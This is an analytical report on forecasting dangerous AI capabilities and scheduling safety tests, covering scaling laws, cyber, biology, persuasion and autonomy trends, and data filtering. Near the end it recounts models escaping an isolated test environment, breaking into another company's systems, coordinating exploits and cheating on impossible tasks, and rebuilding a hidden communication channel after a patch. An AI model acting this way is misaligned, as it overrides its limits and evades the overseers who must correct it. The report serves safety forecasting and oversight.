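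The jump from 0% to nearly 100% on the puzzle language is the best evidence against forecasts from pretraining data. Cheng and colleagues found that training Qwen3-14B on mathematics often lowered pass@1024 on mathematics tests, but raised it from 34% to 51% on a planning task where the model had rarely succeeded. They also report that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. But the original model may already have had some of these strategies, because 16 answers have a 44% chance of missing a strategy that the model uses 5% of the time.

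A score of zero has the same weakness. The Qwen3 model failed all 12,800 attempts on the puzzle language, but this shows only that its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%. So part of the dispute is about how rare success must be before an ability counts as absent.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reconciles much of the evidence with a controlled experiment. They pretrained small models on invented arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. None of the reinforcement learning they tried improved pass@128 on problems of that length. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, improved pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning therefore mainly makes models more reliable on tasks that pretraining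 covered well, and produces new abilities just beyond that range.

The experiments also varied how much of the pretraining data used a second kind of story, which appeared there only in two-operation problems. At 0% or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to transfer to these stories. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. The corpus had to contain simple examples in the new setting, but the model could learn the complex reasoning elsewhere. The 1% figure comes from models with 100 million parameters, and larger ones may need less, as they did with the invented biographies.

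If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, the pretraining data still limits what a model can do, and testers can look for a dangerous ability before that training by sampling the pretrained model many times. If reinforcement learning adds new abilities, forecasters also need to know which problems and tools the developer will use. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that rewards help create abilities when developers combine them with search, interaction, tools or new information. For example, a model with a debugger can learn from the behaviour of a program that no training document describes.

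### The heavy tail in repeated attempts

Repeated attempts can raise success without further training. A model with success rate p on a problem fails all k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, or roughly e^(−pk). If p were 1% on every problem, 37% of problems would remain unsolved after 100 attempts and only 0.004% after 1,000.

Progress is much slower when the test contains many problems with tiny success rates. Suppose that, near zero, the density of problems with success rate p is Cp^(b−1), where C is now a constant. The share still unsolved after many attempts is then

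$$\int_0 C\,p^{\,b-1} e^{-pk}\,dp \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where Γ(b) is a number that depends only on b. With b = 0.5, a hundred times more attempts cut failures tenfold. This is close to Hutter's calculation for a learner that memorises, with attempts in place of training examples. In both, the rare cases turn many exponential curves into one power law.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that, under mild conditions, the power law appears if and only if the success rates have such a tail. They checked this with Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems. Failures fell exponentially on each problem, while the average followed a power law. (Their law concerns the negative logarithm of the success rate, which nearly equals the unsolved share when that share is small.)

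They also found a way to forecast that needs less compute. They estimated the distribution of p and calculated the average curve from it, instead of extending the curve itself. On artificial data, this cut the error in b about tenfold. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) develops this approach to forecast results for more attempts than have been tried.

The value of b is specific to a model and test, and Schaeffer and colleagues estimate it from the model's attempts, not from the training text. A test author could change b by removing the hardest problems. Reinforcement learning can also change the tail of the distribution of success rates across problems. If a model does better after this training when given one attempt per problem but worse when given hundreds, the training must have left more problems with success rates near zero.

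Repeated attempts also help most when it is easy to tell whether one succeeded. A hacker can check automatically whether an exploit worked, so thousands of attempts may be practical. Checking a laboratory protocol is slow and expensive, so single-attempt reliability matters much more there.

### Rare behaviour after release

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries before releasing it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful output, then extrapolated the highest of these probabilities to a larger number of queries, n. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions

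$$-\ln p_{\max}(n) \propto n^{-c}$$

where c is a constant fitted to the ten riskiest queries. Suppose that the riskiest of 100 queries produces the output one time in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 one time in 10,000. The formula then predicts about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

Forecasts of the risk at 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten in 86% of misuse cases. Across all settings for the riskiest query, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence, which is a crude substitute for measuring useful help. The forecasts also relied on later queries resembling the test queries, but attackers adapt their queries to get around a model's refusals.

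*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared forecast rates of misbehaviour with the rates in real use of OpenAI's models. To make the forecasts, the researchers had a new model write the next reply in earlier ChatGPT conversations and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing the results. Those forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they were better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

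Their threshold for detecting a new behaviour was about 0.003%, so a behaviour they missed could still occur about 30,000 times in a billion replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers models towards harmful outputs to estimate rarer probabilities with fewer samples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of rare, severe resource use in 12 models. All of these methods need a trained model to sample from, so they can inform a release decision but not a forecast made before training.

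### What still holds after post-training

The scaling law for loss still describes the model that reinforcement learning starts from. Within one training recipe, that model's loss also predicts the result well, as the chess experiments show. But an exponent derived from the corpus does not determine how steep the reinforcement learning curve is or where it levels off.

A skill must still appear in the corpus with some minimum frequency. The arrival formula estimates when pretraining alone will teach a skill, but reinforcement learning may need only an occasional success to build on, so the formula's forecasts will tend to be too late. They should be most reliable for factual recall, because a reward of 1 or 0 shows only whether a guess was right and does not supply a fact the model never stored. If the model can look the fact up with a search tool, frequency in the training text matters less.

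Of the forecasts made from pretraining data, the shape of a capability's rise is the least likely to survive later training. If pretraining alone needed a hundredfold increase in compute to raise success from 10% to 90% along a logistic curve, going from 1% to 90% would take about 1,200 times the compute, or more than four years at the recent growth rate. If reinforcement learning can make the same improvement in one run, a capability that seemed to rise smoothly in pretrained models will appear suddenly in finished ones. Measured trends in agents' abilities are therefore a better guide to the shape than pretraining data alone, because they include the effects of post-training.

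## Which dangerous capabilities have scaled smoothly so far?

Tests of released models give a partial record of how four dangerous capabilities have grown: help with biological weapons, cyberattack, persuasion and long autonomous work. Much of it comes from METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Both usually plot results against time, because developers rarely publish how much compute a model used. At the recent growth rate of compute, a gain counts as sudden if it takes less than about 17 months and as smooth if it takes nearly three years or more.

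### Help with biological weapons

Of the four capabilities, biological knowledge most resembles the invented biographies that Gu and colleagues mixed into web text. The relevant facts are rare in ordinary writing and concentrated in specialist papers, so models should learn them late. Models should learn them all at about the same time only if the facts are about equally common. That seems unlikely for a whole field, because textbooks often repeat the basics while other details appear in a handful of papers. Scores on a test that averages over many such facts should therefore rise gradually.

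AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD holders and comparable professionals, who scored 38% on biology questions and 48% on chemistry questions. Leading models have since far surpassed the experts in biology and are quickly catching up in chemistry. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

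These results show how capable models have become, but not whether they improved smoothly or in jumps. The best evidence on that is indirect and comes from *Predictable Confabulations*, whose formula for recall implies a very smooth gain. The biology results are compatible with a smooth gain but are a very weak test of it.

AISI cautions that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give. Its testers also ask models to write protocols and troubleshoot experiments, and they report considerable progress on this broader set of skills over two years.

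### Cyberattack

Programming is among the most common subjects in training text, while knowledge of how to exploit a particular kind of flaw is much rarer. A varied set of short hacking tasks requires skills that range from common to rare in that text, so the average score should rise smoothly. A complete attack also requires many steps in a row, so its success rate should stay at zero for a long time before it climbs.

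Performance on the short tasks has improved smoothly, as expected. According to the full version of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and 50% by the time of publication. If that took 20 months, the compute of the largest models grew about 15-fold over the same period. If the success rate follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute, going from 50% to 90% would take about another 15-fold increase, so the full rise from 10% to 90% would take more than a 200-fold increase.

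Complete attacks appear to scale less smoothly. AISI measures them on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must break into without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on AISI's hardest range so far, which has stronger security than earlier ranges and no deliberately planted weakness. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so public versions would not perform this way.

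*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models succeeded in every run, which makes a success rate below about 75% unlikely for either, even with so few runs. But the change from no successes to success in every run cannot be plotted against compute, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute separates the models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra may also differ in more than their generation, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in both an Astra and a Sol version.

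The length of the task could account for much of the jump. An older AISI range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the steps were independent and equally hard, those results would imply success rates of 98.4% and 96.3% per step. A difference of about two percentage points per step would then double the success rate on the whole range. With only ten attempts each, though, the difference between the models could be chance.

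A pass-or-fail score also hides progress once models always pass. By Constantin's figures, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

### Did the 2026 gains follow the earlier trend?

In 2026, models became much better at finding and exploiting flaws in software. AISI tracks this skill with self-contained tasks, each rated by how long it would take a human expert. It estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time.

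In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The first estimate implies growth of about 2.8 times a year and the second nearly 6 times, so a one-year growth forecast would have roughly doubled within three months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI does not know whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

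AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. Reaching 8 hours from there would take about five doublings, or nearly two years at the faster of the two rates. But Mythos Preview, which AISI first reported on about seven months later, in April 2026, solved all six tasks longer than 8 hours on every attempt.

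The size of the break is uncertain because, with only six long tasks and success rates near 100%, the test can no longer measure how far the best models have progressed. A limit of 2.5 million tokens per task also lowers scores. AISI keeps the limit because without it, success rates are too high to calculate a task length.

General software work shows no comparable break. AISI calculates that the length of METR's software tasks that models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. METR (2026) later ran Mythos Preview's successor, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. But these tasks were also not hard enough to set an upper limit on the model's ability.

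So the earlier cyber trend did not predict the gains of 2026, although the software trend came close. The title of the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) fairly describes what defenders now face, but it does not follow that the models learned anything suddenly. A model that makes a quarter as many errors per step as its predecessor can complete tasks about four times as long, which is two doublings at once.

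### Persuasion

Persuasion draws on skills found throughout ordinary text, such as writing clearly, choosing relevant facts and answering objections. These skills differ widely in frequency, and each can improve by degrees. Under either family of theories, persuasion should start improving early and improve smoothly.

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 models of widely different sizes write 720 messages on ten US political issues, then measured how the messages changed the views of 25,982 people. Persuasiveness rose with model size, but with sharply diminishing returns. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Once the researchers adjusted for whether a message was coherent and on topic, the relationship with size was no longer statistically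 significant. Most of the gain from scale therefore came from a better ability to write coherent, on-topic messages, which the larger models had already mastered.

A second study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), used conversations instead of single messages. It covered 19 models, 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 participants. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 percentage points to the average shift in people's views, or about 1.1 points a year at the recent rate of compute growth.

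Post-training mattered more than scale. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made it up to 27% more persuasive. The effects of two versions of GPT-4o, released months apart, differed by 3.5 points, more than the trend would give for a hundredfold increase in compute. The theories predict the smooth relationship with scale, but a forecast based on scale alone would have missed the largest changes.

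### Long autonomous work

Long tasks in programming and research also combine many common skills. Models should progress steadily across a broad set of these tasks, and longer tasks should become feasible later than short ones.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows exponential growth in the time horizon, the length of task that a model succeeds at half the time. It uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software. With an enlarged set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record and every 130.8 days since 2023. The older set gave 165.3 days since 2023, so changing the tasks alone shortened the estimate by about a fifth.

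The rate has otherwise held up well. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons of individual models were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Progress in 2023 and 2024 probably looked faster than it was, because leading models crossed much of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks are about equally hard for AI.

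If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical, success on tasks of a given length rises from 10% to 90% as the horizon grows about 160-fold. At the rate since 2023, that growth takes about 2.6 years, during which training compute grows 70-fold. By this estimate, the average gain is in the grey area, close to smooth.

Performance on individual tasks seems to rise less smoothly. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Some of this consistency is luck, because METR normally runs each task six times, and a model that succeeds 90% of the time has a 53% chance of six successes in a row. Even so, the smooth curve seems to be partly an average over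 tasks that a model either can or cannot do, so a developer worried about one specific task would see a steeper rise than METR's curve shows.

The speed of the trend is harder to reconcile with the scaling laws. If errors per step fell in proportion to the loss above its floor, and the loss followed Liu and Gore's formula, doubling the horizon would take 64 times the compute, or about two and a half years of compute growth. Each doubling has taken just over four months. Either the loss on the tokens that matter for long tasks falls much faster than the average loss, or most of the progress comes from post-training, better tools and longer reasoning.

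People who extrapolate this trend have still been surprised. In January 2026, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about 5 hours, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the record-holding model, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result was compatible with either no change in the trend or a large acceleration. METR now considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks.

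In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns in its full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress remains exponential in some areas but is weaker where the work needs judgement. When models designed new tests of AI ability, METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so the weaker progress on judgement may have more to do with the training method than with how often judgement appears in text.

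### Do the trends support the theories?

| Capability | Shape the data suggest | Measured trend | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological knowledge | Late, but smooth on average | Well above experts on AISI's biology questions | Compatible, but the shape is unknown |
| Short hacking tasks | Smooth | From just over 10% to 50% in under two years; much faster growth in 2026 | Yes until early 2026 |
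| Complete cyberattacks | Long flat stretch, then a rapid rise | From no successes to all successes between two OpenAI models | Yes, but task length alone could explain it |
| Persuasion | Smooth and early | About 1.6 points per tenfold increase in compute | Yes |
| Long autonomous work | Smooth on average | Horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 | Yes for the shape; much faster than the average loss implies |

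The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any account of learning, including both families of theory, would predict smooth averages on a test that covers enough different tasks. The only clear jump came from a test with a long chain of steps, and such a test would have produced a jump regardless of the training data.

A trend across released models also mixes the effects of scale, data and training method, because a newer model usually has more compute, different training text, more reinforcement learning and better tools. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, match the cyber skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. More compute, better data or training on other models' answers could have narrowed it, but it isn't possible to tell which from the scores alone.

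At least one capability, reasoning without written steps, seems to follow pretraining closely. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that it improves as pretraining improves. Developers rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, so this ability makes oversight harder. It may also be easier to forecast from pretraining loss than skills that depend heavily on later training.

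### Removing the data

To find out what the data contribute, researchers need to change the data and keep everything else the same. Developers have started to do something like this for safety reasons, by removing dangerous material before training.

If a filter removes nine-tenths of the text that teaches a skill, the skill becomes ten times rarer in the training data. Gu and colleagues' law predicts that a model would then need about 54 times the compute to learn it, while the arrival formula predicts 100 times. At the recent growth rate of compute, the filter would delay the skill by two and a half to three years. It would prevent the skill only if it caught all of that text and the model had no other way to work the skill out.

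In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filtered models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge but were no worse at unrelated tasks. They also resisted relearning that knowledge when trained further on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

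This is good causal evidence that such knowledge depends on a small and identifiable part of the training text. It does not show whether the knowledge increases smoothly with scale, because all the models were the same size. Filtering removed the facts, but the models could still reason with dangerous information when it was supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried something similar with hacking. Before releasing the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general coding (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3 (Constantin, *Moonshot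 releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

The removed material therefore accounted for 9.5 points of a 57-point gain, or about a sixth. This fraction understates its effect somewhat, because scores have little room to rise near 100%. On a logistic scale, the share is just over a quarter. Most of the improvement still came without any material that Moonshot had identified as being about hacking.

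### Why did one filter work so much better?

The contrast fits the distinction between rare, concentrated knowledge and common component skills. A model cannot easily guess a specialist fact about a pathogen, so removing the papers that contain it leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. Exploiting a software flaw takes much the same understanding of code as finding and fixing a bug, and Moonshot deliberately kept the text and tasks that teach this understanding. If this is right, data filtering can hold back biological knowledge for some time but will do little to limit cyberattack skills unless developers also give up some of the model's programming ability.

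However, the two cases differ in too many other ways to establish this. The most important difference is when the filtering took place. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the text from the start. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) says that the new Kimi has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in post-training. If K3's pretraining text included hacking material, the released model would still have the hacking knowledge its base had learned, and removing such material from later stages would only have kept it from getting more practice.

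Maier adds that K3.1 Pro received much more reinforcement learning than K3, across hundreds of kinds of task. The extra training affects the comparison with K3, but not the one between the two versions of K3.1 Pro, as long as their training was otherwise the same. Moonshot's launch post lacks the detail of a technical report, so outsiders cannot tell how much material Moonshot removed or how much its filter missed.

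Filtering biology text might also work less well at Kimi's size than it did in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in that experiment, though it uses only some of them for each token. Larger models can learn rarer things, so the few relevant documents that slip through a filter might be enough for K3.1 Pro but far too few for a small model.

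The tests also differ in that questions about biological threats mostly measure what a model knows, while Moonshot's test measures whether a model can complete a task by trial and error. An agent that can run code can discover facts about a program that weren't in its training text, much as the filtered biology models could use facts from a search tool.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training models of several sizes from scratch, filtering biology text from some and the same share of hacking text from others. If frequency determines when both capabilities appear, removing 90% of the relevant text should raise the compute needed for each to 50 to 100 times the original amount. If hacking depends mainly on general coding skill, it should need almost the same compute as before.

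## How often should developers test for dangerous capabilities?

A sudden gain is most dangerous if it happens between two tests, because the model could become harmful before anyone notices. How often developers should test therefore depends on how steeply a capability rises. Current company policies take little account of this and mostly schedule tests around new releases or at fixed intervals.

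### From multiples of compute to release dates

The first policies scheduled tests by growth in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests at each doubling, earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at each fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework at each sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests for every three months of fine-tuning progress.

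Anthropic also wanted a safety buffer, so that any model passing its tests would still be well short of the dangerous level after a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 it dropped the buffer and lengthened the testing interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) gives the reasons. The company had finished one round of tests three days late and found that the extra time improved them. In one domain, its tests could not establish the sixfold buffer because no available technique could predict it with confidence.

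Anthropic judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Nobody has yet shown how to predict how smoothly a capability will improve with scale.

OpenAI dropped its multiple for a different reason. Training models to reason can produce new capabilities with less additional training than before, so the company was releasing better models more often. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the multiple with automated tests that the company can run frequently, plus occasional "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour.

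### What triggers a test now

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses much greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research.

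These deadlines determine when Anthropic publishes its analysis, but not how often it runs the tests. The rule for more capable models is also partly circular, because Anthropic must already have measured a model's abilities to know that the rule applies.

OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, agents that substantially extend what its systems can do, and major changes in deployment, such as letting users fine-tune a model. It also covers minor updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. OpenAI can test a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest the unfinished model could already pose a severe risk.

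Google DeepMind dropped its fixed multiple in 2025. Its framework from that year calls for regular tests with an "alert threshold", a score indicating that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. This rule comes closest among the company rules to matching the margin to the speed of improvement.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires a full risk assessment before release. It also requires lighter tests at trigger points that each developer chooses, such as elapsed time, training compute or stage of development. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under the EU rules to consider, at least every six months, whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if post-training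 changes a model's capabilities.

### How far apart can tests be?

No company framework contains the following calculation, and the numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a developer tests at each r-fold increase in compute, and that success at a dangerous task rises from 10% to 90% over a W-fold increase. The average number of tests that fall within the rise is

$$\frac{\log W}{\log r}$$

If developers test at each fourfold increase in compute, they will test a capability about three times while it rises over a hundredfold increase. If the capability rises over only a doubling, half the time it will go from nearly absent to nearly complete between one test and the next.

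A test taken while the score is rising may still come late. Suppose the developer raises an alarm at the first score above 10%, and the previous test came just before the model reached 10%. The table shows the score at the time of the alarm, assuming success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute.

| Compute increase from 10% to 90% | Average tests in the rise, at fourfold spacing | Worst-case score at the alarm, fourfold spacing | Worst-case score at the alarm, twofold spacing |
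|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 3.3 | 29% | 18% |
| 10-fold | 1.7 | 61% | 29% |
| 2-fold | 0.5 | Over 99% | 90% |

To test three times during every rise, the developer must set r to the cube root of W. That means testing at each 4.6-fold increase in compute for the smoothest capability in the table, each 2.2-fold increase for the middle one and each 26% increase for the steepest. Over a hundredfold increase, the developer would run 3, 6 and 20 rounds of tests respectively. Testing at every 26% increase requires testing checkpoints during training, because compute grows by much more than that between finished models.

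Testing every six months can be more frequent than testing at every fourfold increase in compute, as the old rules required. At its recent growth rate, training compute increases 2.2-fold in six months. In an example in Anthropic's policy, effective compute grows ninefold a year, or threefold in six months.

Scheduling tests by multiples of total compute works worst during reinforcement learning, which can produce most of a gain while total compute barely grows, as in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero example. A developer who waited for total compute to quadruple would run no tests during that gain. Testing each time reinforcement-learning compute doubled would give about three tests during the same gain.

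### Testing at set levels of loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes another measure, pretraining loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare models by this loss and agree on common limits based partly on it. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. As the loss fell, the models gained new skills, from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and results on open mathematical problems.

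A developer could use loss to decide when to test, since loss reflects better algorithms and data as well as more compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Tenobrus of METR, who considers loss a much better measure than compute alone for this reason. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes began to improve on four tests at about the same loss, which gives some experimental support for using loss this way.

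Pretraining loss is harder to compare across developers. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token without making them more capable. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove that difference. But pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, so developers would need a separate trigger for testing at that stage.

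### Changes with experimental support

Testing again after every change to the data mixture or post-training has the strongest support. Gu and colleagues produced a large gain just by repeating fewer biographies more often, and Sun and colleagues produced one by changing a reward. Tests scheduled by the amount of compute used would probably have missed both gains.

Under OpenAI's framework, fine-tuned and distilled versions of a model below the "High" danger level ordinarily need no further safety measures unless the company has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. The experiments suggest going further and running at least the automated tests on each such version, because a small change in training can produce a large, unexpected gain in capability.

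**Tests on component skills** can reveal progress while success on the whole task is still near zero, as in the example of a 50-step attack. Results from biology support this. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. The component skill improved first, as an early warning should, but nobody knows whether the complete ability will follow, or how soon.

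Training several small trial models with different random seeds makes forecasts more accurate, as it did for the Delphi models. Extra seeds cannot help if every trial model is too small to show the skill, so scores of zero from these models are not evidence that a larger one will be safe.

### Changes that rest mostly on theory

If developers could use the training data to predict how steeply each capability will rise, they could choose a separate testing interval for each one. They would list the facts or skills that a dangerous task requires and estimate how often each one helps to predict the training text. Under the quanta theory's arrival formula, fitting three tests into the rise would mean testing at each doubling of compute if those frequencies span a threefold range, or at each 4.6-fold increase if they span a tenfold range.

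The experiments with biographies support the idea, since models learned facts of equal frequency at the same time. But no one has used such estimates to predict how steeply a real capability rises in a large model. A developer could reasonably use them to add tests where the data suggest a sudden rise, but using them to justify fewer tests elsewhere would be much riskier.

Safety margins could also depend on the width of the rise. Suppose the developer raises the alarm at 1% success and wants safeguards in place before the model reaches 10%. On the same logistic curve, if the full rise takes a hundredfold increase in compute, the model gets from 1% to 10% over a 12-fold increase. If the full rise takes a tenfold increase, the model gets there over a 3.5-fold increase, and if the full rise takes only a doubling, over less than a 1.5-fold increase. An alarm at 1% would give Anthropic's old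 sixfold buffer only for capabilities whose full rise takes at least a 27-fold increase. Testers would also need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing even one success when the success rate is 1%.

For steeper capabilities, developers would have to watch for precursors during training. In Howe's blind tests, this worked for one copying circuit in two-layer models, but no dangerous capability has a known internal precursor. One behavioural precursor came before an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to a timeline cited by CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank), models in training had used shared infrastructure weeks earlier to coordinate exploits and cheat on impossible tasks. OpenAI patched the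 weakness and resumed training, but the models rebuilt their communication channel within days.

A rule requiring new cyber tests after any unauthorised exploit might have given several weeks' warning of the attack. However, people recognised the exploit as a precursor only afterwards, and one case is not enough to estimate how often similar behaviour is not followed by an attack.

### What an alarm costs

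More tests mean more false alarms. If a developer tests for 10 capabilities in each of 20 rounds, and each test has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. Repeating a test before acting on an alarm would remove most false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by a badly designed test.

Under policies that demand proof of safety, an alarm can mean only that the developer could not rule out danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026 with Astra, then an unreleased model. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the "High" level for cyberattack. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*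 (2026), after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the more dangerous "Critical" level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

The tests let OpenAI respond before releasing the model, as a mid-development check should, but the response was disruptive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release, prompted partly by the Hugging Face incident. The company's largest planned run remained on hold. Continuous monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. Few developers will often accept such delays and extra computation because of an unproven statistic about training text.

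The tests vary widely in price. A successful run on AISI's hardest cyber range costs only a few hundred dollars, so developers could afford to repeat that test at many checkpoints. They can't run a laboratory trial with 153 people at every doubling of compute. The theories predict a smoother average rise for biological knowledge than for complete cyberattacks, so developers may be able to space the most expensive tests furthest apart. Testing more often without secure isolation could also cause the harm it is meant to prevent, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test.

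### Gains that no schedule would catch

A test can detect only a capability that someone thought to look for. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be and writes that "we may not be testing for them today". The structure of the training data is little help in identifying them, because a forecaster must name a skill before estimating how often the text uses it.

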